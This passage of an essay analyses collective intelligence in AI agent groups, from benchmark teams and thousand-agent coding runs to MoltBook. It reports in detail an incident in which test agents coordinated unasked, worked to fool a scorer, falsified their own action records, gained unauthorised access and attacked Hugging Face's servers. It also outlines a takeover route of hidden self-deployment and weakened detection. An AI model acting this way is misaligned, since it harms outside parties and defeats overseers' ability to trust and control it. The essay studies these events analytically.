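But their group had a serious flaw. The orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment, but they ran only a small trial of the fix. The result shows that a low success rate is not enough to make a group worthwhile, though it does not rule out a better customer-service team.

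### Gaining most and overtaking

If the threshold is roughly right, weak members gain the most from working together. This supports the claim about weak agents, but it does not mean that a group of them outperforms a strong system. Suppose an agent solves 20% of a set of problems and a group of its copies solves 30%. The group solves 50% more problems than the single agent, but still far fewer than a system that solves 60% on its own.

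In the preprint, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. The best group of each model solved 48%, 50% and 48% respectively, so the best groups of both Gemini models did slightly better than GPT-5.2 alone. With 100 tasks and four kinds of group to choose from, a lead of three to five points could easily be chance. The statistical model also predicted that a hybrid group would do best for all three models, but in each case another arrangement did better.

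On Finance-Agent, Google's models averaged 28.0% alone and 74.0% in centralised groups, which put the groups ahead of OpenAI's single agents at 46.5%. But the 46.5% includes OpenAI's small models, so it understates the strongest single system, and the groups could take more steps than the single agents. OpenAI's models also reached 79% in groups of their own, and a developer with the best model can likewise organise copies of it.

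Replacing some of a group's strong models with weaker ones had different effects depending on how the group was organised. When Kim and colleagues tested centralised groups on BrowseComp-Plus, the mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2.0 points higher. For example, one GPT-5 and two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, while three copies of GPT-5 scored 50%. Mixed groups could save money because the smaller model is cheaper, but Kim and colleagues attribute most of their success to the stronger member.

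Models outgrow collaboration on particular tasks, not in general as the article's title suggests, because the threshold depends on how often a model succeeds at the task. A model that fixes most ordinary software faults may still fail most attempts to break into a well-defended network, so a group might help it there. People who test for dangerous capabilities are usually interested in tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and the threshold is no reason to ignore groups on those tasks.

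There may also be a lower limit, since Yang and Shi cite work in which small models below a certain level of ability failed to collaborate. A formula with a linear effect cannot capture such a limit. A success rate below 45% doesn't guarantee much of a gain either. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was below that level in *TeamBench* and hardly benefited from working in a team.

### Software flaws per token

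*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) compared coordinated and independent agents at finding software vulnerabilities. The coordinated group had 45 agents, who shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. In the usual approach, independent agents each searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them.

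With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and roughly half of the group's discoveries were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. This suggests that most of the group's apparent advantage came from its freedom to search elsewhere, which a developer could also give to agents that never communicate.

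Calling the two methods "comparable" may slightly understate the group's performance. If half of its 266 discoveries were in the core directories, it found about five there per million tokens, even counting the tokens it spent elsewhere. The independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, too few for a precise comparison, and the group found only 12 of them. Agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialise in certain kinds of flaws, and Anthropic predicts that this specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

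William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks real attacks probably gain more from coordination than this test suggests. He argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) that an independent agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker may have to combine several flaws from different places. An agent that finds one could tell the others what to look for. Several agents working at once can also do more before the defenders respond. Neither tokens per vulnerability nor the equal-budget test measures this advantage in speed.

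The point about speed is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether agents can also combine their discoveries well, because tasks that reward coordination also make it difficult. Anthropic asked groups of between 10 and 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, with agents writing code that depended on other agents' code. All the games were bad. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, many changes conflicted and never became part of the shared program, especially in the larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of the changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

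### Groups that split or agree on the wrong answer

Discussion can help most when each agent knows something the others do not. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents some shared facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, and giving each agent other facts that the rest lacked. The shared facts favored the wrong option, and the unshared facts favored the right one. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than a coin flip. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If one agent can be given all the information, that works better than dividing it among several agents and relying on discussion.

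Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes the Flag Game, which researchers at NTT Research and Harvard used to study larger groups. Each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag, and the group has to identify the flag's country. Accuracy rose with the number of agents up to 16, then fell as the groups grew to 128, even though each additional agent added to the cost. In one case, 16 agents agreed on the right country, but 64 split between two countries.

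More agents see more of the flag, but they also produce more interpretations of it, since a red and white stripe fits many countries. In a large group, a wrong answer may have enough supporters that they keep convincing each other, even while support for the right answer grows. The researchers call a group polarised if it has no strong consensus and at least two answers each have the support of a quarter of the agents. The peak at 16 applies to this game and these models, and other tasks may have a different peak or none.

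A group can also agree too easily. Suppose agents cannot judge who is right, and one after another copies a randomly chosen peer until they all agree. The probability that they settle on an answer then equals the share of agents who started with it. If 60% start with the right answer, the group ends up unanimous and wrong 40% of the time, whereas a majority vote at the start would have been right. This is an extreme case because real agents also consider evidence, but unanimity after a long discussion can still be weaker evidence than a majority before it.

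Which model combines the information also matters. The best result in the Flag Game came from a group in which GPT-5.4, the stronger model, was the manager and reviewed reports from GPT-4o observers. The same arrangement did much worse with GPT-4o as manager. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web searches, where strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. A likely explanation is that the hard part of the Flag Game is fitting the reports together, while the hard part of a web search is finding the right page.

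## Runs with a hundred to ten thousand agents

Several of the groups described so far stopped improving once they grew past a modest size. Accuracy in the Flag Game peaked at 16 agents, and Wang and colleagues' team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. But in the second half of 2026, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI reported successes with groups of a thousand agents or more. Only Microsoft's researchers varied the number of agents while keeping the model, the task and the time limit fixed.

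### A thousand programmers without a manager

In a very large group, an orchestrator can become a bottleneck. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to act as an orchestrator, which pauses whenever it needs an answer that a worker hasn't finished. This method took 28% less time than having workers think separately and combining their results at the end. But an orchestrator with a thousand workers would have to plan a thousand pieces of work and fit them together.

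Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, did without an orchestrator. (Several of them had worked on the earlier system at Microsoft Research.) Every agent gets the same instructions, apart from its own number, and repeats five steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current state of the shared work and recent notes from other agents.
2. It picks a piece of work and announces it in a public note called a claim. If two claims overlap, the agents concerned sort it out by direct message.
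3. It does the work in its own copy of the program and posts anything it learns that others could use.
4. It checks the result and revises it until it is good enough.
5. It merges the result into the shared version. If this conflicts with someone else's changes, it takes in the latest version, resolves the conflict and tries again.

Most notes are limited to 100 characters, and agents can search the full history. The instructions describe notes about failed ideas as the most valuable kind, because they stop other agents from wasting time on the same ideas.

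Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier, similar design in which 16 agents shared a codebase and, for $20,000, wrote a compiler that could build the Linux operating system. But it was unclear whether agents of equal rank could work together in much larger numbers. Anthropic found that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they must work with long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Agensh may avoid some of this trouble because its agents communicate mostly through short notes and finished code.

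Zhan and colleagues tested the system on five of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents have to rebuild existing software. They chose the five on which leading models did worst on average, including the video software FFmpeg, the programming language PHP and the document converter pandoc. The agents can run the original program, but they can't read its code or use the internet. After six hours, hidden tests measure how closely the new program matches the original. All the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

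| Task | Number of agents | Share of tests passed | Gain per doubling of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five programs | 1 to 8 | 19.31% to 20.68% | 0.5 points |
| Average of five programs | 8 to 32 | 20.68% to 26.52% | 2.9 points |
| Average of five programs | 32 to 128 | 26.52% to 28.78% | 1.1 points |
| pandoc | 1 to 128 | 33.89% to 50.94% | 2.4 points |
| pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.94% to 55.06% | 1.4 points |

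Larger groups also reached a given score sooner. On pandoc, the group of 128 had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, the group of 32 by one hour, and the group of eight by an hour and a half. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

### Logarithmic returns

The last column of the table is useful because returns to the number of agents are often roughly logarithmic, like the returns to the number of learners in Henrich's model. Each doubling adds the same amount, so with n agents the score is

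score = a + b · log₂ n

where a is the score of one agent and b is the gain per doubling.

On pandoc, returns were somewhat worse than logarithmic, since the gain per doubling of agents fell from 2.4 points to 1.4. The gain per agent fell much more steeply, from about 0.13 points for each of the first 127 additional agents to less than 0.005 for each of the next 896. The averages over five programs don't follow a logarithmic curve closely either, because most of the improvement came between eight and 32 agents. With so few results, the logarithmic formula is only a rough summary.

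Late starts explain only a small part of the slowdown. To reduce conflicts over who would do what, Zhan and colleagues launched one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 agents started an hour and three quarters after the first. The agents had about 4,800 hours of working time in total, compared with about 700 for the group of 128. The gain per doubling of working time, rather than per doubling of agents, still falls from 2.5 points to 1.5.

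A better explanation may be that some work has to wait for other work. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Additional agents help only while there are enough steps ready to start. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 128 agents can finish it 9.3 times as fast as one agent, and 1,024 agents only 9.9 times as fast. (Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies a similar concern to research as a whole.)

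The scoring could also make returns look worse than they are. If a group passes the easy tests first, each later point takes more work, so the curve flattens even if the agents cooperate as well as before.

### Integrators and reviewers

Zhan and colleagues read the agents' logs to see how they organised themselves. In groups of eight, agents agreed on how their modules should connect and then built them separately. In groups of 32, more agents checked each other's work. In the PHP task, several agents had approved a contribution when another found a case where it failed. They withdrew their approval, the agent that wrote it fixed the problem, and the group reviewed the work again before merging it.

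In groups of 128, agents began to specialise, choosing reviewers with relevant experience and going back to the same ones later. Two agents on the pandoc task worked out a procedure for merging code, in which the agent that wrote a change tested it and a second agent checked and merged it. Other agents adopted the procedure, and after some failures they revised it so that the second agent handled the whole process.

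With 1,024 agents, several did the same specialised job. Some became integrators that merged other agents' code. An agent with finished work could contact a few integrators, hand the code to the first that accepted and cancel the other requests. When an agent failed at something, another with experience in the same area could take over.

These specialists were copies of one model with the same instructions, so they differed only in what they had seen and done during the run. That difference can still be useful, because an agent that has spent three hours on tables has information about them that a fresh copy lacks. But the examples don't show how common such roles were or whether they improved the scores. To test whether specialising helped, Zhan and colleagues would have to prevent it and see whether the group did worse. The instructions also told agents to make claims, share findings and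 merge their own work, so the agents did not invent the whole organisation themselves.

### What a single agent could do with more time

The large groups clearly pass the best-member test, because they did better in six hours than one agent did in the same time. It is unknown whether they pass the equal-budget test, because Zhan and colleagues fixed the time but not the total computation, and they don't report how many tokens each group used. A single agent would need about 29 days to match the working time of the group of 128, and more than six months to match that of the group of 1,024.

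It might do very well with that time or run out of useful things to try. Zhan and colleagues had to prompt the single agent automatically to keep looking for work, because a lone agent rarely continues for the full six hours.

Smaller experiments give some idea of what to expect at this scale. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a directory with agents that worked independently on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A communicating team did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with the size of the team. Another task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Park and colleagues caution that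 independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

A fourfold saving in agents is large, though on a logarithmic curve it is worth only two doublings. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared a group of four agents with one agent that worked for longer. The group needed about twice as many tokens to do equally well, but it could in theory finish in half the time. Sharing discoveries therefore seems better than working separately, but one long run may use fewer tokens than either if the agent can sustain it.

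### A known proof

Anthropic has reported a case in which a larger group used less computation than a smaller one for the same task. In September 2026, a researcher and dozens of agents completed the first full formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which lets a computer check every step. They took 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents repeated the formalisation in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens.

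The team had one lead and 999 helpers, so a hierarchy can work at this size too. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work, which probably spared the lead much of the bookkeeping that would otherwise overwhelm it. Some limits on size came from hardware rather than from how well agents cooperate. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

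The improvement can't be credited to the larger team alone. The second team ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) that the first project had proved. It also had a list of 59 intermediate statements leading to the theorem, so much of the work of dividing up the problem was already done.

### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

In the largest run, on the order of 10,000 agents worked at the same time on an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the group's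 proof that a singularity can occur when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's researchers started on 1 September with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, consult a stored copy of the internet, and send messages only within their own group. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. In two of them the flow always stays smooth, and in the other two it can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to separate groups.

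The breakthrough began with an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on them for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about the Euler result. Its researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and include them in new prompts, and the successful group had received this help.

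The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify a version for the proof checker Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of what the agents wrote was therefore their own reasoning rather than messages, unlike in debates where agents read every answer and reply in each round. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

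The proof shows what a very large group of very strong agents can do, but it provides little evidence of how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI moved agents between problems, changed their prompts and switched to a further trained version of the model during the work, so even a graph of progress against tokens would mix up the effects of these changes. OpenAI describes no attempt by a single agent, or by 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, so there is nothing to compare the group with. People also made some important decisions, such as which problem to concentrate on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

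### Does a larger group buy intelligence or speed?

Runs like these have encouraged the idea that enough agents could do almost anything. Noah Giansiracusa argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can do together. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but thinks they do much less to make harder problems solvable. The measured gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents, and the gap between assumed and measured gains becomes enormous when Naam extends both curves to a billion agents.

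If each further doubling of agents in the pandoc runs added 1.4 points, a million agents would pass about 69% of the tests, and passing 90% would take nearly 50 billion. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems. He adds that he has less experimental data than he would like and may have to revise his view.

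One weakness of the argument is that a small gain can be enough to cross a threshold. One more step can complete a proof, and one more flaw can give an attacker access to a network. If somebody needed a program that passed half of pandoc's tests within six hours, one agent would fail and 128 would succeed. A large company can also afford ten doublings, and whenever the price of running an agent halves, the same money buys another. Logarithmic returns are therefore more reassuring the further away the threshold is, and very reassuring if the threshold is passing 90% of pandoc's tests.

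Speed is also a capability, at least when there is a deadline. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for all 88 hours, they put in about 880,000 hours, or a century of work for one agent, though the true figure is probably lower because some agents joined late. Even if one agent could eventually have found the proof, nobody would have waited that long. Faster groups could also speed up AI research itself. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is only as useful as giving one agent three to five times as much computation, but he still thinks this could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

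Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is still useful, and a longer run on pandoc could test it. If a single agent reached 51% after 29 days, the group of 128 would only have been faster. If it stopped improving at 40%, the group would have achieved something that time alone could not.

Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, wondered how much the question matters while the underlying models keep improving. All the large groups described here used such models. GPT-5.6-sol was among the strongest models available, Anthropic used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's internal model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The members of these groups were weak only in that one could not do the job alone in the time allowed.

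So Wang and colleagues' teams of ten small models are still better evidence about weak agents than any of these larger runs. A more direct test would be to run Agensh with a cheap, older model on pandoc and see whether 1,024 copies beat 33.89%, the score of a single GPT-5.6-sol agent.

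## Groups of agents that formed without being designed

The large groups at Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all had designers who gave the agents a goal and a way to share their work. Two other groups in 2026 had no such designer. In July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, more than two million agents were free to work together but rarely did.

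### A request for help

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and budget, and did not intend them to communicate. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to exploit with the vulnerability provided, so many agents had no chance of success. Although the agents ran strong models, they were weak at most of the tasks they later discussed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of those tasks came from a set of 198, out of 898 in total, that none of the company's models had ever solved.

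On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

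Agents had used boards like this before, and had been leaving each other notes during OpenAI's training runs since May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using and incidentally erased their messages, but agents set up two new boards within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI believes the habit came from other training, in which it does let agents delegate work and talk to each other. OpenAI may therefore have taught the agents to form groups, even though nobody designed this one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that AI companies will do more training of this kind, because the benefits of working in parallel grow as tasks get longer.

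### Owners, holds and sacrifices

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these and received a perfect score. But some of them had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. The group spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include, and OpenAI reports that the work did not improve the agents' scores. The mistake had a common source in the paper, and communication spread it further as experienced agents passed it on to new arrivals.

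Some agents worked on substituting easier test programs, and others on falsifying the records of their own actions or interfering with the scoring. The agent closest to an orchestrator arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with it. But it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later, as other coordinators became busier.

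The resulting organisation resembled Agensh, Microsoft's system for a thousand programmers, whose instructions tell agents to claim work and share their findings. OpenAI's agents had no such instructions, but they came to recognise owners of shared files, "hold" messages that asked others to wait, and vetoes. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

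These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

New conventions spread by imitation, much as techniques do in the theory of the collective brain. By 9 July, the board was so long that messages were hard to find. One agent made itself a mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to write to it there. Later, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and copied the idea so that it would have less to read. By 13 July, the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

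Some members risked their own tasks for the group. Certain information became available only after an agent submitted its answer and stopped running, and some tests could crash the agent performing them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs this way. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing, and wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

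As that remark suggests, volunteers often had little to lose, since many thought their tasks were impossible or that they had already disqualified themselves. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged that the benefit didn't justify the risk to its task. Still, the investigators noticed no agents that let others do the work.

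The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' interest in the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper access. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in, most of them hoping for clues about how the scorer worked.

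Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The group broke into dozens of servers and obtained some private data, but apparently nothing that helped with the scorer. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. These included all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped.

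### Could one agent have done the same?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Its members built easier versions of many test programs, learned part of how the scorer ran, developed tools to falsify some of their own records, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. A long-lived agent has a large budget, so if the judgement is right, the group passed something close to the equal-budget test.

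However, the investigators mostly qualify this judgement in a footnote. They write that telling how difficult some of the milestones were would take more experiments or a closer look. The group never reached its main goal, a general way to get past the scorer, and much of its coordination may have been a distraction. Anthropic's failed attempts to have groups of agents build a game are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The footnote's only argument for the judgement is that a lone agent could not have carried out some of the experiments.

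An agent that has stopped running cannot read the result of its own experiment, but this is a limitation only because each agent gets one run. If a single agent could restart after each failure and read its earlier notes, it could carry out the same experiments one after another. The group's advantage in these cases may therefore have come from having many runs and a record that connected them, which a developer could also give to one agent.

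The attack is better evidence that the agents gained by combining their discoveries, which Anderson expected to happen in real attacks. One agent found the first way in and another took it further. But the agent that found the way in had also found the credentials, so it might have managed the next step too if it had worked alone for longer.

There is no control group to settle the matter. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, but comparing them with the members would be misleading, because agents were more likely to find the board if their tasks were impossible or they used a lot of reasoning. A better experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks twice, once with a board they could read and once without. OpenAI has locked away the model mainly responsible and says even its own researchers cannot use it, so the experiment would probably need a different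 model.

The investigators also had to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check thoroughly. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents in the incident were.

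This affects the judgement about milestones more than the basic counts. The analysis traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, so there is little doubt that the investigators had transcripts from the agents that used the board. OpenAI agrees that sharing work and computing power made the agents much more capable as a group than any one of them was alone, but it based this partly on the same investigation.

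About 95% of the agents in the incident ran an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the incident provides no evidence that many cheap models could match the best one. The agents combined computing power that OpenAI had allocated for separate tasks and used it for a purpose of their own. This shows that limiting each agent's computing power does not limit how much a group can use on one project.

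### A warning or a lapse in security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and Platformer describes how much the investigation changed her understanding. In the typical publicly known case of cheating six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or looked up an answer. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She describes this as her personal view, and it goes further than the investigators' joint report.

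In the route she has in mind, agents inside an AI company would set up a hidden deployment of themselves, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and bring newer models into the group as the company handed more of its work to AI. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by around February 2027. She also fears that later groups will hide their actions better, so people may not get such a clear warning again.

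"More than halfway" is hard to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The group was certainly larger, more cooperative and more ambitious than any earlier one of its kind. But its members attacked Hugging Face mainly to pass a test. A takeover would seem to require goals that last beyond the task, or at least tasks that give agents a reason to hold on to power. Still, it is worrying that so many agents were willing to attack an outside company for a test score.

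Several commentators were sceptical when OpenAI first disclosed the incident. Willison (2026) cited an article by Martin Alderson, who asked whether it was a runaway agent or a very bad marketing stunt. Alderson also pointed out that Hugging Face is an unusually exposed target because it runs untrusted models and code in so many places. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the disclosure was public relations first and an admission of fault second.

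The later investigation makes it very unlikely that the incident was a stunt. OpenAI did not pay the investigators for their assessment. It could redact their report, but they state that, apart from the redactions they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Hutchins could still be right about how OpenAI presented the incident. Alderson's point about Hugging Face also stands, and a break-in at a better-protected company would have been stronger evidence of what the agents could do.

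Others blame OpenAI's negligence. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money replies that blaming negligence misses the point, and cites Cotra's remark that agents started to coordinate earlier in AI development than she had imagined. Better precautions would probably have prevented this attack, but they would not have changed what the agents could do together once they had found each other.

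### Two million agents on a social network

The agents' message board reminded the journalist Ingram of MoltBook, which he dismisses as a pseudo-AI sideshow. On MoltBook, agents post, comment and vote without a script, and anyone can watch. Li and colleagues used it for their *Superminds Test*, in which a group shows collective intelligence if it does better than its best member. They created probing agents that looked like ordinary members, posted tasks with known answers, and then did nothing to steer the discussion.

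The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic problems. MoltBook's agents left 98.4% of them without a comment. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole produced it for 0.14%. MoltBook clearly failed the best-member test, since GPT-5.2 working alone answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues chose these two as the most capable models in common use on the platform and ran them with their reasoning turned off, so the best member could probably have scored higher.

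Most of the gap came from questions that attracted no comments. Of the 35 that did, four received a correct answer from at least one agent, while the two models working alone solved five and seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from discussion. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting question. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better with the hints, five did worse and one did the same.

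Two easier tasks help explain the failure. In one, a probing agent asked a school arithmetic question, and other probing agents each supplied one of the necessary facts in a comment. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no outside comment, but when agents attempted an answer, they were right 11 times out of 12. This suggests that many of the agents could have combined information from others if they had tried. The other task was to continue a sequence of numbers, which only required reading the last number and posting the next. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the rest were correct.

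The comparison is somewhat unfair to MoltBook. Li and colleagues put each question directly to the individual models, while an agent on the platform had to come across a stranger's question and decide to answer it. Two million people on an ordinary social network might also ignore most exam questions. The test therefore measures what the agents do without being told to, and they might do much better if someone assigned them the work. Still, the agents engaged little with other posts too. Discussions across the platform rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under popular posts.

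### Why only one of them worked together

The agents on OpenAI's board had a reason to help each other. A general way to fool the scorer would have solved the problem for every agent with an impossible task, so even an agent that cared only about its own score could gain by contributing. On MoltBook, a correct answer to an exam question was useful only to the agent that asked it.

Both groups had a lasting shared record, so a record alone is not enough. MoltBook stores posts and comments with their authors and times, while OpenAI's agents used their board to store work in progress. The board contained about 6,000 files, including programs and notes, and many remained useful after the agents that wrote them stopped running. An agent that arrived on 11 July could begin with the results of three days' research.

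The biggest difference was in how often agents responded to each other. On OpenAI's board, they posted about two messages with information or ideas for every question or request, and at least 24,000 messages were to or from a named agent. On MoltBook, the 2,158 exam questions received 111 comments. OpenAI's agents also had something close to a verifier for much of their work. If one posted a method for getting into a system, another could run it to see whether it worked. An agent that reads another agent's answer to a hard exam question has no comparable way to check it, so it has less to build on.

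Being so alike may also have helped the agents in OpenAI's group. They often seemed to understand each other's heavily abbreviated messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The similarity that lets agents share a mistaken belief may therefore also help them cooperate.

These explanations are uncertain because the two groups differed in other ways. OpenAI's agents ran newer models, some had budgets large enough to work for days, and their training may have encouraged cooperation. A researcher could separate these causes by putting identical agents on two copies of a platform like MoltBook. On one copy, a single discovery would help every agent with its task, while on the other, the tasks would be unrelated. If the agents cooperated only on the first copy, the likely reason would be their common aim.

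Size cannot explain why OpenAI's agents achieved more together than MoltBook's. OpenAI's group had fewer than a thousandth as many members, and its board was already busy when only 53 agents had posted.

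## A mathematical model in which danger depends on the number of agents

If agents cooperate, as most of those on MoltBook do not, a harmless group could become dangerous once it reaches a certain size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, worked out when this would happen to a population of misaligned agents that tries to increase its numbers. They took the idea from ecology. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. If members of a species help each other enough, the species can have a critical population size, below which it dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

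*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also derives indicators of AI risk from ecological models. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not expect precise predictions from it.

### Growth without cooperation

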